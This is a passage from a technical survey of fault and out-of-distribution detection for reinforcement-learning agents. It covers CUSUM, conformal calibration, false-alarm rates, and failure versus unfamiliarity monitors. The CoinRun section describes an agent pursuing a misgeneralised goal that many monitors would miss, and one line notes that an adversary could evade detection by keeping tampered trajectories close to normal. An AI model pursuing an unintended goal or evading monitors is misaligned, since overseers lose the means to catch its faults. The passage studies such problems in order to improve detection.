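| Calibrating for each time step instead of overall | +0.009 | 16.4 steps shorter |
| Averaging over 20 steps instead of using one | +0.040 | 4.0 steps longer |

The reverse model, the new idea in the paper, did not help. The 95 per cent interval for its effect on AUROC runs from −0.004 to 0.001, so any average benefit on these faults is probably tiny. Mittag and colleagues suggest that the calibration had already removed the difficulty the reverse model was meant to cancel, or that the two models made similar errors because they learned from the same transitions. They recommend ACTI-Forward, which is simpler and raises the alarm slightly sooner. They write that without this comparison they would have credited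 ACTI's high ranking to the wrong mechanism.

Averaging over twenty steps helped most, but PEDM scores each transition by itself. ACTI's lead over PEDM was 0.041, about the same as the gain from averaging. The two figures cover different severity levels, so we cannot simply subtract one from the other. A fairer comparison would give PEDM the same averaging and calibration, and its remaining disadvantage might then be small.

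### How much knowing the action helps

In an early pilot with one policy and the ordinary comparison of early and late steps, including the action seemed to raise AUROC by 0.09. With ten policies per environment and matched times, the gain was 0.010. Mittag and colleagues changed both the number of policies and the comparison, so it is unclear from these two figures how much each change contributed to the drop.

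Score drift probably contributed. When the researchers repeated the test with imaginary faults in normal runs, eight of the fifteen detectors appeared to find them, including ACTI, PEDM and the window statistics. ACTI's state-only variant did not, so an ordinary comparison would have given ACTI an advantage over it that had nothing to do with faults. DEXTER did not either, which makes it less likely that drift explains its results in Cartpole, although Cartpole was not one of the six environments.

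A second check confirmed that the matched comparison had not removed the real signal along with the drift. The researchers divided each pair of runs into blocks of 25 steps and randomly swapped the labels "faulty" and "fault-free" within blocks. They did this 1,000 times to estimate the AUROC expected by chance. All fifteen detectors scored significantly higher with the true labels, including the weakest, the Lyapunov detector, at 0.630.

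The average gain of 0.010 may understate how useful the action can be, because the policies in the study almost always chose the same action in the same state, so a model could usually infer the action from the state. Mittag and colleagues expect a larger benefit for policies that act more randomly, but they did not test this. The benefit also varied greatly between faults. For observation delay in LunarLander, which the main average leaves out, STI scored 0.517 and ACTI about 0.68. This is consistent with delayed readings looking normal until a detector compares them with the actions. The action-conditioned fault in Breakout was meant to test this benefit directly, but ACTI did no better on it, scoring 0.894 to STI's 0.897.

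The harder faults also changed the ranking of the detectors. PEDM detected the delay best in LunarLander (0.733), and DEXTER+C detected it best in Breakout (0.720). No detector scored above 0.65 on the action-conditioned fault in Acrobot. So although ACTI ranked first in the main average, it is not necessarily the best choice for a particular fault.

### From simulators to machines

The same group designed both the benchmark and the ACTI study, so tests by other researchers would be especially valuable. Those researchers might choose different faults or find weaknesses in the matched comparison that its inventors did not look for. The group has made such tests easier by releasing the benchmark's code, trained policy and results.

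All the experiments in this section were run in simulators. Nasvytis and colleagues leave real settings to future work, and Mittag and colleagues note that their study does not capture real sensor noise, worn hardware or several faults at once. The faults they simulate also begin at a fixed time. Wear in a real robot's bearing has no exact onset, so an experimenter would have to decide when the robot became OOD before labeling any steps.

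The matched comparison is also difficult to make on a real machine. An experimenter can restart a simulated run from the same seed and leave out the fault, but nobody can repeat a real flight with the same gusts of wind. An engineer could instead compare each step with the same step of many normal flights, much as ACTI does in its calibration. This would remove the average drift, but part of any remaining difference could come from the weather or the starting position. She would need enough normal flights to know how much those vary.

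## How much evidence does an alarm need, and where should its threshold be set?

A high AUROC means faulty steps tend to score higher than normal ones. An engineer still has to decide what score should trigger the alarm and how many suspicious steps to wait for. Both choices trade missed faults against false alarms, and there is a limit to how much she can reduce one without increasing the other.

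### The limit on every detector

A detector divides all possible trajectories into a set $F$ that it flags and a set that it lets pass. Let $P$ be the distribution of trajectories in the normal environment and $Q$ their distribution after a change. The total variation distance between them is the largest gap between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ assign to any one event $E$. Landing in the set $F$ is such an event, so

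$$Q(F) - P(F) \;\le\; \max_E\,|Q(E)-P(E)| \;=\; \mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

$Q(F)$ is the detection rate and $P(F)$ is the false-alarm rate. If the distance between the distributions of normal and changed trajectories is 0.2, a detector that flags 5 per cent of normal trajectories can flag at most 25 per cent of changed ones. If the two distributions are identical, no detector can beat guessing, even though the environment has changed. If a robot enters a slippery corridor in 1 per cent of episodes, the corridor cannot raise the distance for one episode above 0.01. Anyone who tampers with an agent's inputs can exploit this limit by keeping the altered trajectories statistically close to normal ones.

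The limit hardly matters in a simulator without noise. When there is no wind and no engine is firing, the lander's current state determines its next one, so a detector with an exact model of the physics could in principle recognise a gravity of −10.001 from a single step. Real detectors fail to do this because their learned models are inexact.

The limit matters when there is noise. Suppose the lander flies in gusty wind and a model predicts its next velocity. The prediction errors are scaled so that normal errors follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a fault shifts the average to 0.5. For a single error, the total variation distance between the normal and faulty distributions is about 0.20, and the best possible test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate detects the fault only 13 per cent of the time. If the engineer averages 50 independent errors, the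 test can detect the fault 97 per cent of the time at the same false-alarm rate.

### Adding up the evidence

She does not have to fix the number of steps in advance. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, weighs each observation as it arrives by comparing how probable it is with and without the fault. For the prediction error $x_t$, with density $f_0$ in normal flight and $f_1$ after the fault, the weight is the log-likelihood ratio

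$$\ell_t = \log\frac{f_1(x_t)}{f_0(x_t)} = 0.5\,x_t - 0.125.$$

Each error gets a weight, which is positive if the error is above 0.25, indicating a fault, and negative if it is below. The weight averages −0.125 per step in normal flight and +0.125 after the fault. Wald's test adds up the weights and stops when the total is high enough to conclude that there is a fault, or low enough to conclude that there is none.

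The test suits a fault that is either present from the start or absent throughout. If the lander's fault begins at step 400, the test will usually have ended long before then, with the lander classified as healthy. Continuing to add to the total would not help much, because after 400 normal steps it averages −50, and it would take 400 faulty steps, on average, to bring it back to zero.

The cumulative sum (CUSUM) procedure solves this by never letting the total fall below zero. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), an account of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, traces it to Page in 1954. Its update rule is

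$$W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + \ell_t), \qquad W_0 = 0,$$

and the alarm sounds when $W_t$ reaches a threshold $b$. If the first four errors are −1.0, 1.5, 0.1 and 2.0, their weights are −0.625, 0.625, −0.075 and 0.875, and the total goes from 0 to 0.625, 0.55 and 1.425. A long normal flight therefore cannot build up a debt that hides a later fault.

The CUSUM detector in *OOD-RL-Bench* uses a version that needs no likelihoods. Mittag and colleagues subtract the normal average $\nu$ and a slack term $k$ from each deviation $e_t$:

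$$g_t = \max(0,\; g_{t-1} + e_t - \nu - k).$$

With $\nu = 0$ and $k = 0.25$, this is the rule above on a different scale. The slack $k$ is half the shift that the engineer wants to detect. It also sets the smallest shift she can reliably detect, because the total still tends to fall if the average deviation rises by less than $k$.

### How long an alarm takes

Lorden asked in 1971 how fast a detector can be if false alarms must be rare. He required the average time to a false alarm to be at least some number of steps $L$, and measured the expected delay in the worst case, over all possible starting times of the change and all earlier observations. According to *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025), a survey of the statistician T. L. Lai's work, Lorden showed that CUSUM with the threshold $b = \log L$ meets this requirement and is nearly optimal when $L$ is large, and Moustakides proved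 in 1986 that CUSUM with a suitable threshold is exactly optimal. These results apply to independent observations. For large $L$, the delay is approximately

$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\log L}{I},$$

where $I$ is the average weight $\ell_t$ per step after the change. $I$ is also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat.

In the example, $I$ is 0.125 nats per step. If the engineer accepts one false alarm per 10,000 steps, the delay is $9.21/0.125$, or about 74 steps. Accepting only one per million steps would raise the delay to just 111 steps or so, because it grows with the logarithm of $L$. The size of the shift matters more. Halving the shift cuts $I$ to a quarter, which raises the delay at one false alarm per 10,000 steps to about 295 steps.

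The formula is rough at this scale. A more accurate standard approximation suggests that a threshold of $\log 10{,}000$ causes only about one false alarm per 140,000 steps. If the engineer lowers the threshold until there is one false alarm per 10,000 steps, the delay falls to about 49 steps.

Banerjee, Liu and How (2016), in *Quickest Change Detection Approach to Optimal Control in Markov Decision Processes*, apply the same theory to an agent. If $P_0$ and $P_1$ are the transition functions before and after the change, each step's weight is

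$$\ell_t = \log\frac{P_1(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}{P_0(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}.$$

The policy's own action probabilities cancel out because the policy is the same before and after. But the average weight still depends on the policy, which determines how often the agent takes the actions that the change affects. If the agent's visits settle into stable long-run proportions, we can write it as

$$I_\pi = \sum_{s,a} \bar d(s,a)\; D\bigl(P_1(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\big\|\,P_0(\cdot\mid s,a)\bigr).$$

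Here $\bar d(s,a)$ is the share of steps after the change on which the agent is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ (an undiscounted occupancy). $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence for that state and action, and it is zero for pairs that the change does not affect.

If the fault affects only the lander's main engine, and the policy fires it on 10 per cent of steps, the average evidence falls to 0.0125 nats per step and the delay rises to about 737 steps. That is longer than a 500-step run, so the engineer would have to carry the accumulated evidence over from one flight to the next. The fault may also change how often the policy fires the engine. If the weakened engine needs more burns, the delay will be shorter.

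The figure of 737 assumes that the detector knows which action is affected and gives the other steps a weight of zero. A CUSUM that used $0.5x_t - 0.125$ on every step would effectively miss the fault. On the 90 per cent of steps without the main engine, the weight would still average −0.125, so the overall average after the fault would be −0.1 and the total would keep returning to zero. An engineer who doesn't know which of the four actions to suspect could run a separate CUSUM for each and allow each CUSUM one false alarm per 40,000 steps. The delay would then be about 850 steps, only modestly longer than 737.

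### Correlated errors and unknown changes

If normal prediction errors are correlated, high ones tend to cluster, and an ordinary CUSUM counts each as independent evidence. With a correlation of 0.5 between successive errors, the threshold of $\log 10{,}000$ would cause a false alarm every few hundred steps. The engineer can correct for this by computing each weight given the earlier observations. The survey *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) describes this as a generalised CUSUM, and Lai proved in 1998 that it remains nearly optimal for dependent data if the average weight settles to a constant $I$ and some technical conditions hold. Detection is still slower, because correlated errors contain less information. In the example, the average weight falls to a third of its value for independent errors, and the delay rises from 74 steps to about 221.

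Dependence between states is a problem mainly when the model misses it. A lander's successive heights are strongly correlated, but Banerjee and colleagues' weights account for this by conditioning each new state on the previous state and action. They don't account for correlation that the model misses, such as when a gust lasts for twenty steps and pushes all the prediction errors the same way.

A bigger obstacle is that the engineer rarely knows $P_1$, because she cannot list every way an engine might fail. *Change Detection of Markov Kernels with Unknown Pre and Post Change Kernel* (2022) presents a method that needs neither transition function in advance, with an upper bound on the average delay and a lower bound on the time between false alarms. The method assumes that the influence of the starting state fades at a uniform rate, which poorly describes a single descent from the air to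 the ground. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) proves a bound on the delay for a process with only two states, which would not fit a lander.

### Accumulation in practice

This theory does not imply that adding up an arbitrary anomaly score will work well. DEXTER+C applies CUSUM to DEXTER's anomaly scores, which are not log-likelihood ratios, and subtracts only their average under normal conditions, with no slack. Nasvytis and colleagues set DEXTER+C's threshold so that 1 per cent of held-out normal runs would trigger an alarm. They applied the same rule to Haider and colleagues' detector, PEDM, and called the result PEDM+C.

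When pure noise became correlated, DEXTER+C raised the alarm after 20 to 28 steps on average, while PEDM+C never did. On severe disturbances in Cartpole, PEDM+C needed 1 to 3 steps and DEXTER+C at least 50. But when a strong outside force acted on the Reacher arm, PEDM+C hardly ever raised an alarm before the run ended, even though PEDM had an AUROC of 0.98. DEXTER+C raised one after 55 steps, although DEXTER's AUROC was only 0.69. Nasvytis and colleagues do not explain this. Perhaps a few very large prediction errors in normal runs made PEDM+C's threshold too high.

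Their published procedure also stops the total from falling below zero in use, but not in the calibration runs. A total that can go negative reaches lower peaks, so the threshold set from those runs is too low. If the scores behave like a random walk around their average, the true false-alarm rate is about 2 per cent per run instead of the intended 1 per cent. The missing slack causes more trouble in longer runs, because without it nothing pulls the total back towards zero. On the same assumption, runs four times as long as the calibration runs would have a false-alarm rate of nearly 40 per cent.

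In their study of transition irreversibility, Mittag and colleagues found long delays for both methods that accumulate scores. Their CUSUM detector took 182 steps and DEXTER+C took 132, compared with 46 for plain DEXTER and 11 for their own ACTI. These numbers are not directly comparable, because most of the detectors had thresholds that let them flag 5 per cent of normal steps, whereas DEXTER+C's threshold came from the highest total in each normal run. A detector that flagged 5 per cent of steps at random would have an average delay of only 19 steps. Real detectors' chance alarms come in clusters, so the wait for one is usually longer, but some of the short delays must still be due to chance. Researchers could measure this by recording how soon each detector raises an alarm in a fault-free copy of the same run.

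### Probing for a fault

If the delay depends on how often the agent takes the affected action, the agent could take it more often on purpose. In the example, firing the main engine on half of all steps would cut the delay from 737 to 147 steps. Veeravalli, Fellouris and Moustakides (2023), in *Quickest Change Detection with Controlled Sensing*, study how to choose such actions when the observer has a finite list of possible changes but does not know which one will happen. Their procedure works as follows:

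1. From a window of recent observations, it estimates which change on the list fits best.
2. It takes the action whose results would differ most if that change had happened.
3. At a few scheduled times it acts at random, in case the estimate is wrong and the chosen action cannot correct it.
4. It adds up the evidence with a CUSUM and raises the alarm at a threshold.

As false alarms become rarer, the delay approaches the shortest possible one, which is $\log L$ divided by the information from the most revealing action. This happens only if random actions are rare. An observer who explores on a fixed share $\varepsilon$ of steps waits longer by a factor of roughly $1/(1-\varepsilon)$, so exploring on 20 per cent of steps adds about a quarter to the delay. Veeravalli and colleagues also have to assume that at least one action reveals each change, because better exploration can't help detect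 a change that no action reveals.

Their standard example is a sensor that can watch only one location at a time. Moving the sensor does not change what happens at any location, but an agent's probe changes the agent's own situation. A car that brakes briefly on a straight, empty road learns something about the ice with little risk, but the same test on a bend may cause the skid it was meant to prevent.

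Probing also reduces reward. Banerjee and colleagues point out that the best policy for earning reward may be poor at detecting a change, and that ignoring this can lose a lot of reward in the long run because the agent follows an outdated policy until it notices the change. They propose a strategy with two thresholds, which outperformed standard change detection in their simulations. With two thresholds, an agent can respond cautiously, taking a few actions to test for a change when the evidence is moderate and switching policies only when it is strong.

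Probes also change the agent's occupancy. A detector fitted on ordinary descents may flag the extra engine burns as unfamiliar, even if the engine is fine. The engineer would need fault-free recordings that include the probes.

### False alarms per step and per run

Most detectors in this literature have no model of the fault, so engineers set the threshold from normal data alone. They then have to decide whether a tolerable false-alarm rate refers to steps or to runs. Suppose that a detector flags 1 per cent of normal steps. If the steps were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a 500-step run would be

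$$1 - 0.99^{500} \approx 0.993.$$

So about 99 per cent of fault-free flights would trigger an alarm. Correlation between scores lowers this figure because the flagged steps bunch together. Each flight still averages five flagged steps, but if they come in bursts of ten, there is on average one burst every two flights, and about 39 per cent of flights trigger an alarm. With bursts of fifty, about 10 per cent do. The rate per step is the same in all three cases, so the engineer cannot infer from it how often the alarm will interrupt a flight.

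If the steps were independent, a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per run would require a rate of 0.002 per cent per step, or one step in 50,000. Thirty runs contain at most 15,000 steps, too few to estimate the threshold for that rate. An easier method is to set the threshold from the highest score in each normal run. This accounts for correlation within a run, though it reduces up to 15,000 scores to thirty.

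PEDM's results show how much the threshold matters. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, PEDM had the best AUROC of the eight detectors, 0.927, but with its threshold at the highest normal score it took 297 of the remaining 334 steps to detect the scaled dynamics. A detector based on window statistics, with an AUROC of 0.899 and a more lenient threshold, took 27 steps. In Mittag and colleagues' later study, where PEDM was allowed to flag 5 per cent of normal steps, its average delay was 12.5 steps. The faults and environments differed too, but the threshold probably explains much of the improvement. At that threshold, PEDM flags about 25 steps in a normal run of 500.

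### When faults are rare

Even a low false-alarm rate can mean that most alarms are false. Suppose that one run in 1,000 is faulty, and that the detector flags 95 per cent of faulty runs and 1 per cent of normal ones. In 100,000 runs there are 100 faulty ones, of which the detector catches 95. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 normal runs. The share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{95}{95+999} \approx 0.087,$$

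or about 9 per cent. An AUROC does not reveal this because it ignores how common faults are.

For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1 per cent per run. A detector that accumulates evidence can achieve this with a fairly small added delay. By the delay formula, making false alarms ten times rarer adds $\log 10 / 0.125$, or about 18 steps, in the example with the half-unit shift. Such a delay may make the alarm useless just before touchdown, though it may be acceptable high above the ground.

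Whether 9 per cent is good enough depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Suppose an alarm always prevents the crash a fault would have caused, and a false alarm only makes the lander abort its descent. The 999 needless aborts are then worth accepting if a crash costs more than about eleven times as much as an abort. The calculation changes if a human supervisor checks the alarms, because someone who finds nothing wrong ten times out of eleven may stop checking. The threshold therefore depends on how often faults occur, what each mistake costs and what the fallback is. The engineer cannot learn any of these from normal recordings.

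### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration is a way to control the false-alarm rate without assuming that scores follow a bell curve or any other particular shape. The engineer collects $n$ scores from normal operation and compares a new score with them by computing a p-value:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of reference scores at least as high as the new one}}{n+1}.$$

If she raises an alarm whenever $p \le \alpha$, the false-alarm rate is at most $\alpha$. With 99 reference runs and $\alpha = 0.01$, the alarm sounds only if the new run's highest score exceeds the highest score of every reference run. A normal new run is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 1 per cent chance of coming first.

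This 1 per cent is an average over all the sets of 99 runs that the engineer might have collected. In about one set in seven, the true false-alarm rate is above 2 per cent because none of the 99 runs scored very high. With thirty reference runs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/31, so she cannot guarantee a rate below 3.2 per cent.

The argument requires the scores to be exchangeable, meaning that every reordering of the data is equally probable (*Conformal Blindness*, 2026). The steps of a closed-loop run are not exchangeable, because the lander starts high and ends low, each state depends on the one before, and anomaly scores often drift even when nothing is wrong. If the engineer pools thousands of steps as if they were exchangeable, the false-alarm rate may be right on average but far too high near the ground and far too low near the top of the screen. Whole runs are more likely to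 be exchangeable, provided that they have independent random starts and come from the same policy in the same conditions.

Retraining the policy breaks exchangeability even between runs. One possible repair is to weight the reference scores. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) summarises the method, which gives each reference point $x$ the weight

$$w(x) = \frac{dP_{\text{test}}(x)}{dP(x)},$$

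the ratio of its probability in the new conditions to its probability in the old ones. If a new policy enters a corridor ten times as often as the old one, each recorded visit counts ten times as much. The guarantee holds only if the weights are correct, and no weight can make up for a place that the old policy never entered. The engineer must also take care to weight only for changes she accepts. If she estimates the weights from data collected during a fault, she will teach the detector that the fault is normal.

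### Conformal tests that run over time

A single p-value, like a single prediction error, may miss a small change that lasts. Conformal test martingales combine p-values over time through a series of bets. The detector starts with a wealth of 1 and bets at each step that the next p-value will be small, at odds that are fair if nothing has changed. In normal operation the wealth does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026), which presents a software package for such tests, demonstrates them with $\alpha = 0.001$, so the alarm sounds when the wealth reaches 1,000.

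One simple bet multiplies the wealth by $0.5/\sqrt{p}$ when the p-value is $p$, so a p-value of 0.01 multiplies it by 5 and a p-value of 1 halves it. Five p-values of 0.01 in a row take the wealth from 1 to 3,125 and set off the alarm. The limit $\alpha$ applies to the whole period of monitoring, however long it lasts, unlike a false-alarm rate per step.

Each new score usually joins the reference set after it is tested. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) describes how scores from after a shift gradually fill the reference set, so that later ones look typical and the evidence weakens. A fixed reference set avoids this, but the p-values then depend on each other because they all use the same reference scores.

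*Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) accounts for this dependence exactly. With nine reference scores and no shift, the chance that the first new score exceeds all nine is 1/10. If it does, the chance that the second also exceeds all nine rises to 2/11, because the nine may have been unusually low. The detector bets at these corrected odds, so its limit on false alarms holds however long monitoring lasts.

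Neither method removes the original difficulty for an agent, because both assume that normal scores are exchangeable. If an engineer applied such a test to a lander at every step, it might raise an alarm simply because scores rise near the ground. She could use one p-value per run, but she would learn of a fault only after several flights. She could also compare each step with the same step of her reference runs. Each p-value would then be valid on its own, but successive p-values within a flight would still be correlated, so the betting argument would fail when she multiplied them.

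Conformal tests can also miss a drastic change. *Conformal Blindness* proves that the p-values may have exactly the same distribution after a change as before, even if the detector's score uses full knowledge of the normal data. Suppose a lander's prediction errors are normally positive or negative with equal probability, and a fault makes them all positive without changing their sizes. A detector that scores squared errors gets the same scores as before. The total variation distance between the normal and faulty error distributions is 0.5, so a detector that kept the sign could catch the fault within a few steps. Calibrating the scores cannot recover the sign, because squaring has already removed it.

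### COTD's guaranteed detection rate

Conformal calibration limits false alarms. Prashant and colleagues make the stronger claim that their detector, COTD, guarantees a detection rate of $1-\delta$ for OOD transitions, where the engineer chooses $\delta$. Their published procedure does not support this claim.

COTD flags a transition if every network's reconstruction error is at or above a cut-off. To set the cut-off, it sorts the normal errors in ascending order and takes the one at position $\delta \times M \times N$, where $M$ is the number of steps and $N$ the number of networks. With $\delta = 0.05$, the cut-off is the 5th percentile of normal errors, so a detector with one network flags about 95 per cent of normal transitions.

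With five networks, all five errors must reach the cut-off. If the errors were independent, all five would do so for $0.95^5$, or 77 per cent, of normal transitions. However the errors depend on one another, the share is between about 75 and 95 per cent. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings a high false-alarm rate, and say that they use several networks to reduce it. But they report only AUROC, which does not depend on the cut-off, so readers cannot tell from their results how high the false-alarm rate is.

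The problem may come from a reversed comparison. In the paper's summary of conformal prediction, a case conforms if its score is above the cut-off, so a cut-off at the 5th percentile accepts 95 per cent of normal cases. With reconstruction errors, normal cases have low scores, so the detection procedure reverses the comparison, but it leaves the cut-off at the low end. Moving the cut-off to the 95th percentile would limit false alarms to about 5 per cent of transitions, but it would not guarantee how many out-of-distribution transitions are detected.

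Even the published cut-off guarantees detection only under an extra assumption, because all the calibration data come from the normal environment and contain no information about errors elsewhere. With one network, the detection rate is at least 95 per cent if errors on OOD transitions exceed any given cut-off at least as often as normal errors do. With five networks, the same assumption guarantees only about 75 per cent, because the rule that reduces false alarms also reduces detections. The assumption can fail. If a robot's motors stop and it stands still, its next state may be unusually easy to reconstruct, and the errors may fall below the cut-off.

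Calibrating the detector differently on normal data could not restore the guarantee, because some changes barely alter the trajectories. The total variation distance between the distributions of normal and changed trajectories is then close to zero, so a detector that flags 95 per cent of the changed trajectories must also flag about 95 per cent of the normal ones.

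## Should a detector look for unfamiliar situations or for likely failure?

The alarms in the last section sound when new data differ from the reference data. Engineers usually install alarms to prevent accidents, but unfamiliar situations often end well. In *Can you trust your Agent?*, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a box from a table and carry it to a goal. They then altered the task without changing the policy and ran 100 episodes of each version. Their results include all four combinations of familiarity and success.

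| Situation | The robot delivers the box | The robot fails to deliver it |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Original task (99 of 100 episodes) | Original task (1 of 100) |
| Unfamiliar | Box starts near the edge of the table (89 of 100) | Box is twice as large in each dimension (86 of 100) |

A detector of unfamiliar situations should raise an alarm for every case in the bottom row, and a detector of failures should raise one for every case in the right-hand column. Their outputs should differ for the one familiar failure and the 89 successes near the edge of the table.

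"Failure" needs a definition too. Haider and colleagues call an episode critical if the box falls from more than 10 centimetres. When they made the box twenty times heavier, the robot failed to deliver it in 18 episodes but dropped it in 30. It therefore dropped the box and still delivered it in at least 12 episodes. Whether that is acceptable may depend on whether the box holds towels or glasses.

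### The case for predicting failure

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a monitor for a classifier should reject wrong answers, whether or not the input resembles the training data. If $f(x)$ is the network's answer and $\Omega(x)$ is the correct one, they define the scope of the model as

$$\mathcal{D}_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}.$$

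They treat OOD detection as a proxy for detecting inputs outside this set. Using this proxy assumes that a network has learned what its training data contain and nothing else.

One of their examples shows how poorly OOD detection can substitute for detecting errors. A network classified 93.7 per cent of unaltered test pictures correctly, 80.4 per cent after moderate brightening and 37.9 per cent after strong brightening. Suppose that half of all pictures are brightened and a monitor flags exactly those, which makes it a perfect OOD detector. With moderate brightening, 80 per cent of its alarms are still for pictures the network classified correctly, and it misses the 24 per cent of the network's errors that occur on unaltered pictures. With strong brightening, 38 per cent of its alarms are needless and it misses 9 per cent of the errors.

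Guérin and colleagues tested six monitors in 54 combinations of network and OOD dataset. They concluded that excellent OOD detection results can give a false impression of safety and don't identify the monitor that is best at catching the network's errors. They also built better monitors by leaving misclassified pictures out of the reference data. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of alarm thresholds, also aims to catch errors and points out that training sets often contain pictures that the network gets wrong. An engineer who fits a detector on lander runs must likewise choose whether to leave out crashes, since the detector will treat any crashes in its reference data as normal.

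An agent has no correct answer for each state, so this definition of scope needs adjusting. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which applies monitors to vision-based landing, uses a looser one, the set of inputs on which the model is acceptably accurate or safe. For an agent, a natural counterpart is the probability that the run will fail if the policy $\pi$ stays in control:

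$$p_\pi(s) = \Pr(\text{the run fails later} \mid \text{current state } s,\ \text{policy } \pi).$$

This probability depends on how well the policy generalises. Suppose that a weak agent fails in half of the runs in which it meets something unfamiliar, and a better agent fails in 5 per cent of them. An alarm for unfamiliarity is then needless half the time with the weak agent and 95 per cent of the time with the better one, so improving the agent makes the alarm less informative. Müller and colleagues warn of alert fatigue, in which people stop responding to an alarm that is usually false, and of agents that keep switching between policies.

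The consequences of an error also depend on the task. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) describes a delivery drone whose vision system misses objects it never saw in training. Missing a distant bird of an unknown breed probably does no harm, but missing a nearby tree may cause a crash, even though both objects may be equally unfamiliar to the vision system. Sinha and colleagues therefore want monitors that use all the robot's sensors to estimate how an error would affect the whole robot, instead of estimating the uncertainty of one component.

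### The case for detecting unfamiliarity

It is hard to estimate $p_\pi(s)$ for an environment that nobody has tested. The engineer can run her lander a thousand times under normal gravity and count the crashes that follow each kind of state, but these frequencies may be wrong once gravity changes. She can build a detector of unfamiliar situations from normal data alone, without having to anticipate the accident.

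Waiting for signs of failure also has drawbacks, because reward is often unavailable after training and a drop in performance may become visible only when the agent can no longer recover. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) criticizes systems that use a vision-language model (a network that interprets images and text) to watch a robot for mistakes, because such systems react only after a mistake has appeared.

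Unfamiliarity also matters because it limits what an engineer can conclude from her tests. The robot arm's 99 successes out of 100 on the original task are weak evidence of how it will perform with a box twice as large, and with that box it succeeded only 14 times. Haider and colleagues note that the strictest definition, which treats everything the agent did not directly encounter in training as unknown, is the most appealing for safety, because the engineer already knows how the agent behaves in the situations it did encounter. However, this definition ignores the agent's ability to generalise. An alarm during a successful run can therefore be a correct warning that the tests no longer apply.

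A detector that looks for unfamiliar situations will miss failures in familiar ones, but the engineer can measure those beforehand. If the robot fails in 1 per cent of ordinary episodes, a few hundred test episodes will probably include a failure, and she can then decide whether to install the policy. She cannot test in advance how the policy will handle a change that nobody foresaw.

### Training an agent to ignore things

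Müller and colleagues describe a conflict between generalisation and detection. To make an agent generalise, researchers often train it to ignore whatever does not affect its task. In domain randomisation, they vary the environment widely during training so that the agent learns to act well despite the variation. Other methods train the network to represent two states the same way if they lead to similar rewards and similar later states.

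The car that Müller and colleagues imagined near a forest fire illustrates the trouble, because good training makes it indifferent to landscape and weather. Let $\phi(s)$ be the policy network's internal description of a camera image. If training has succeeded completely, then

$$\phi(s_{\text{smoke}}) = \phi(s_{\text{no smoke}}),$$

and every anomaly score that an engineer computes from $\phi$ is the same with and without smoke. A detector that uses the raw image could still notice the smoke, but it might also raise an alarm in every new town. Real networks do not discard information so cleanly. Müller and colleagues leave open how much methods for better generalisation harm detection in practice.

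An agent that acts sensibly in new conditions may still need to report them, so deciding how to act is separate from deciding whether to inform someone. For example, a self-driving car does not have to brake when it sees distant smoke, but the operator may want to close the road. Yang and colleagues allow for this in an alternative definition of OOD detection, which covers inputs to which a model "cannot or does not want to generalize". Only people can decide which inputs belong in the second group. The car's developers have to decide that smoke matters and that unfamiliar billboards do not.

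### Competence with the wrong goal

An agent can also generalise its skills without generalising its goal. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, and the best-known example uses the video game CoinRun. Suppose the coin the agent has to reach is at the right-hand end of every training level. An agent that learns to run to the right-hand end earns the same reward in training as one that learns to fetch the coin. If the designers then put the coin somewhere else, the first agent may clear every obstacle, pass the coin and stop at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this behaviour in 2022.

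When Müller and colleagues warned about wrong goals, they meant objectives that people had specified badly. The CoinRun case is worse in one respect, because the reward was correct and the training levels still left it unclear which of two goals the reward was for.

Many detectors would have little to detect. The game's physics are unchanged, so a transition model predicts each step as well as before. The agent's policy strongly favors one move, so its entropy is low. Several estimators of future reward may agree because they all learned that running right leads to reward. A detector that compares whole screens could pick up the coin's new position, but the coin covers only a small part of the screen. If the agent's network has learned to ignore the coin, a detector based on the network's internal description may miss the change.

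A failure detector is not necessarily better. If it learned what success looks like from training runs, it will treat an agent running confidently to the right as successful. Checking whether the agent has collected the coin would catch the failure, but only at the end of the run, and only if someone knows that the coin is the goal. A detector of unfamiliar observations that does not depend on the agent's network seems the better choice here for early warning, even though its score would not show that the goal was the problem.

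### Would the alarms have prevented the drops?

Haider and colleagues' robot-arm experiment compares the two targets. They used three detectors: the distance to the nearest recorded state, a network that predicts several steps ahead, and PEDM, which predicts the next state. First they labelled every step of the altered tasks OOD and computed AUROC as usual. The averages were 0.90, 0.89 and 0.90, so the detectors looked good and almost interchangeable.

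Next they asked whether an alarm would have come early enough to prevent a dangerous drop. For this they chose a fallback, which was to stop moving the arm, and proceeded as follows:

1. They took an episode with a drop and restored its exact starting conditions.
2. They let the policy run until one step before the drop, then stopped the arm.
3. If the box still fell, they repeated the run and stopped the arm one step earlier, and so on until stopping prevented the drop.
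4. They counted an alarm as timely only if it came before this last useful moment.

They set each detector's threshold to flag 1 per cent of steps in the original task. The table gives PEDM's results. The last two columns cover the critical episodes and the remaining episodes of each altered task.

| Altered task | Episodes with a drop | Drops that stopping could prevent | AUROC | Drops flagged in time | Drop-free episodes flagged |
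|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger box | 52 | 51 | 0.99 | 98% | 98% |
| Heavier box | 30 | 30 | 0.78 | 43% | 56% |
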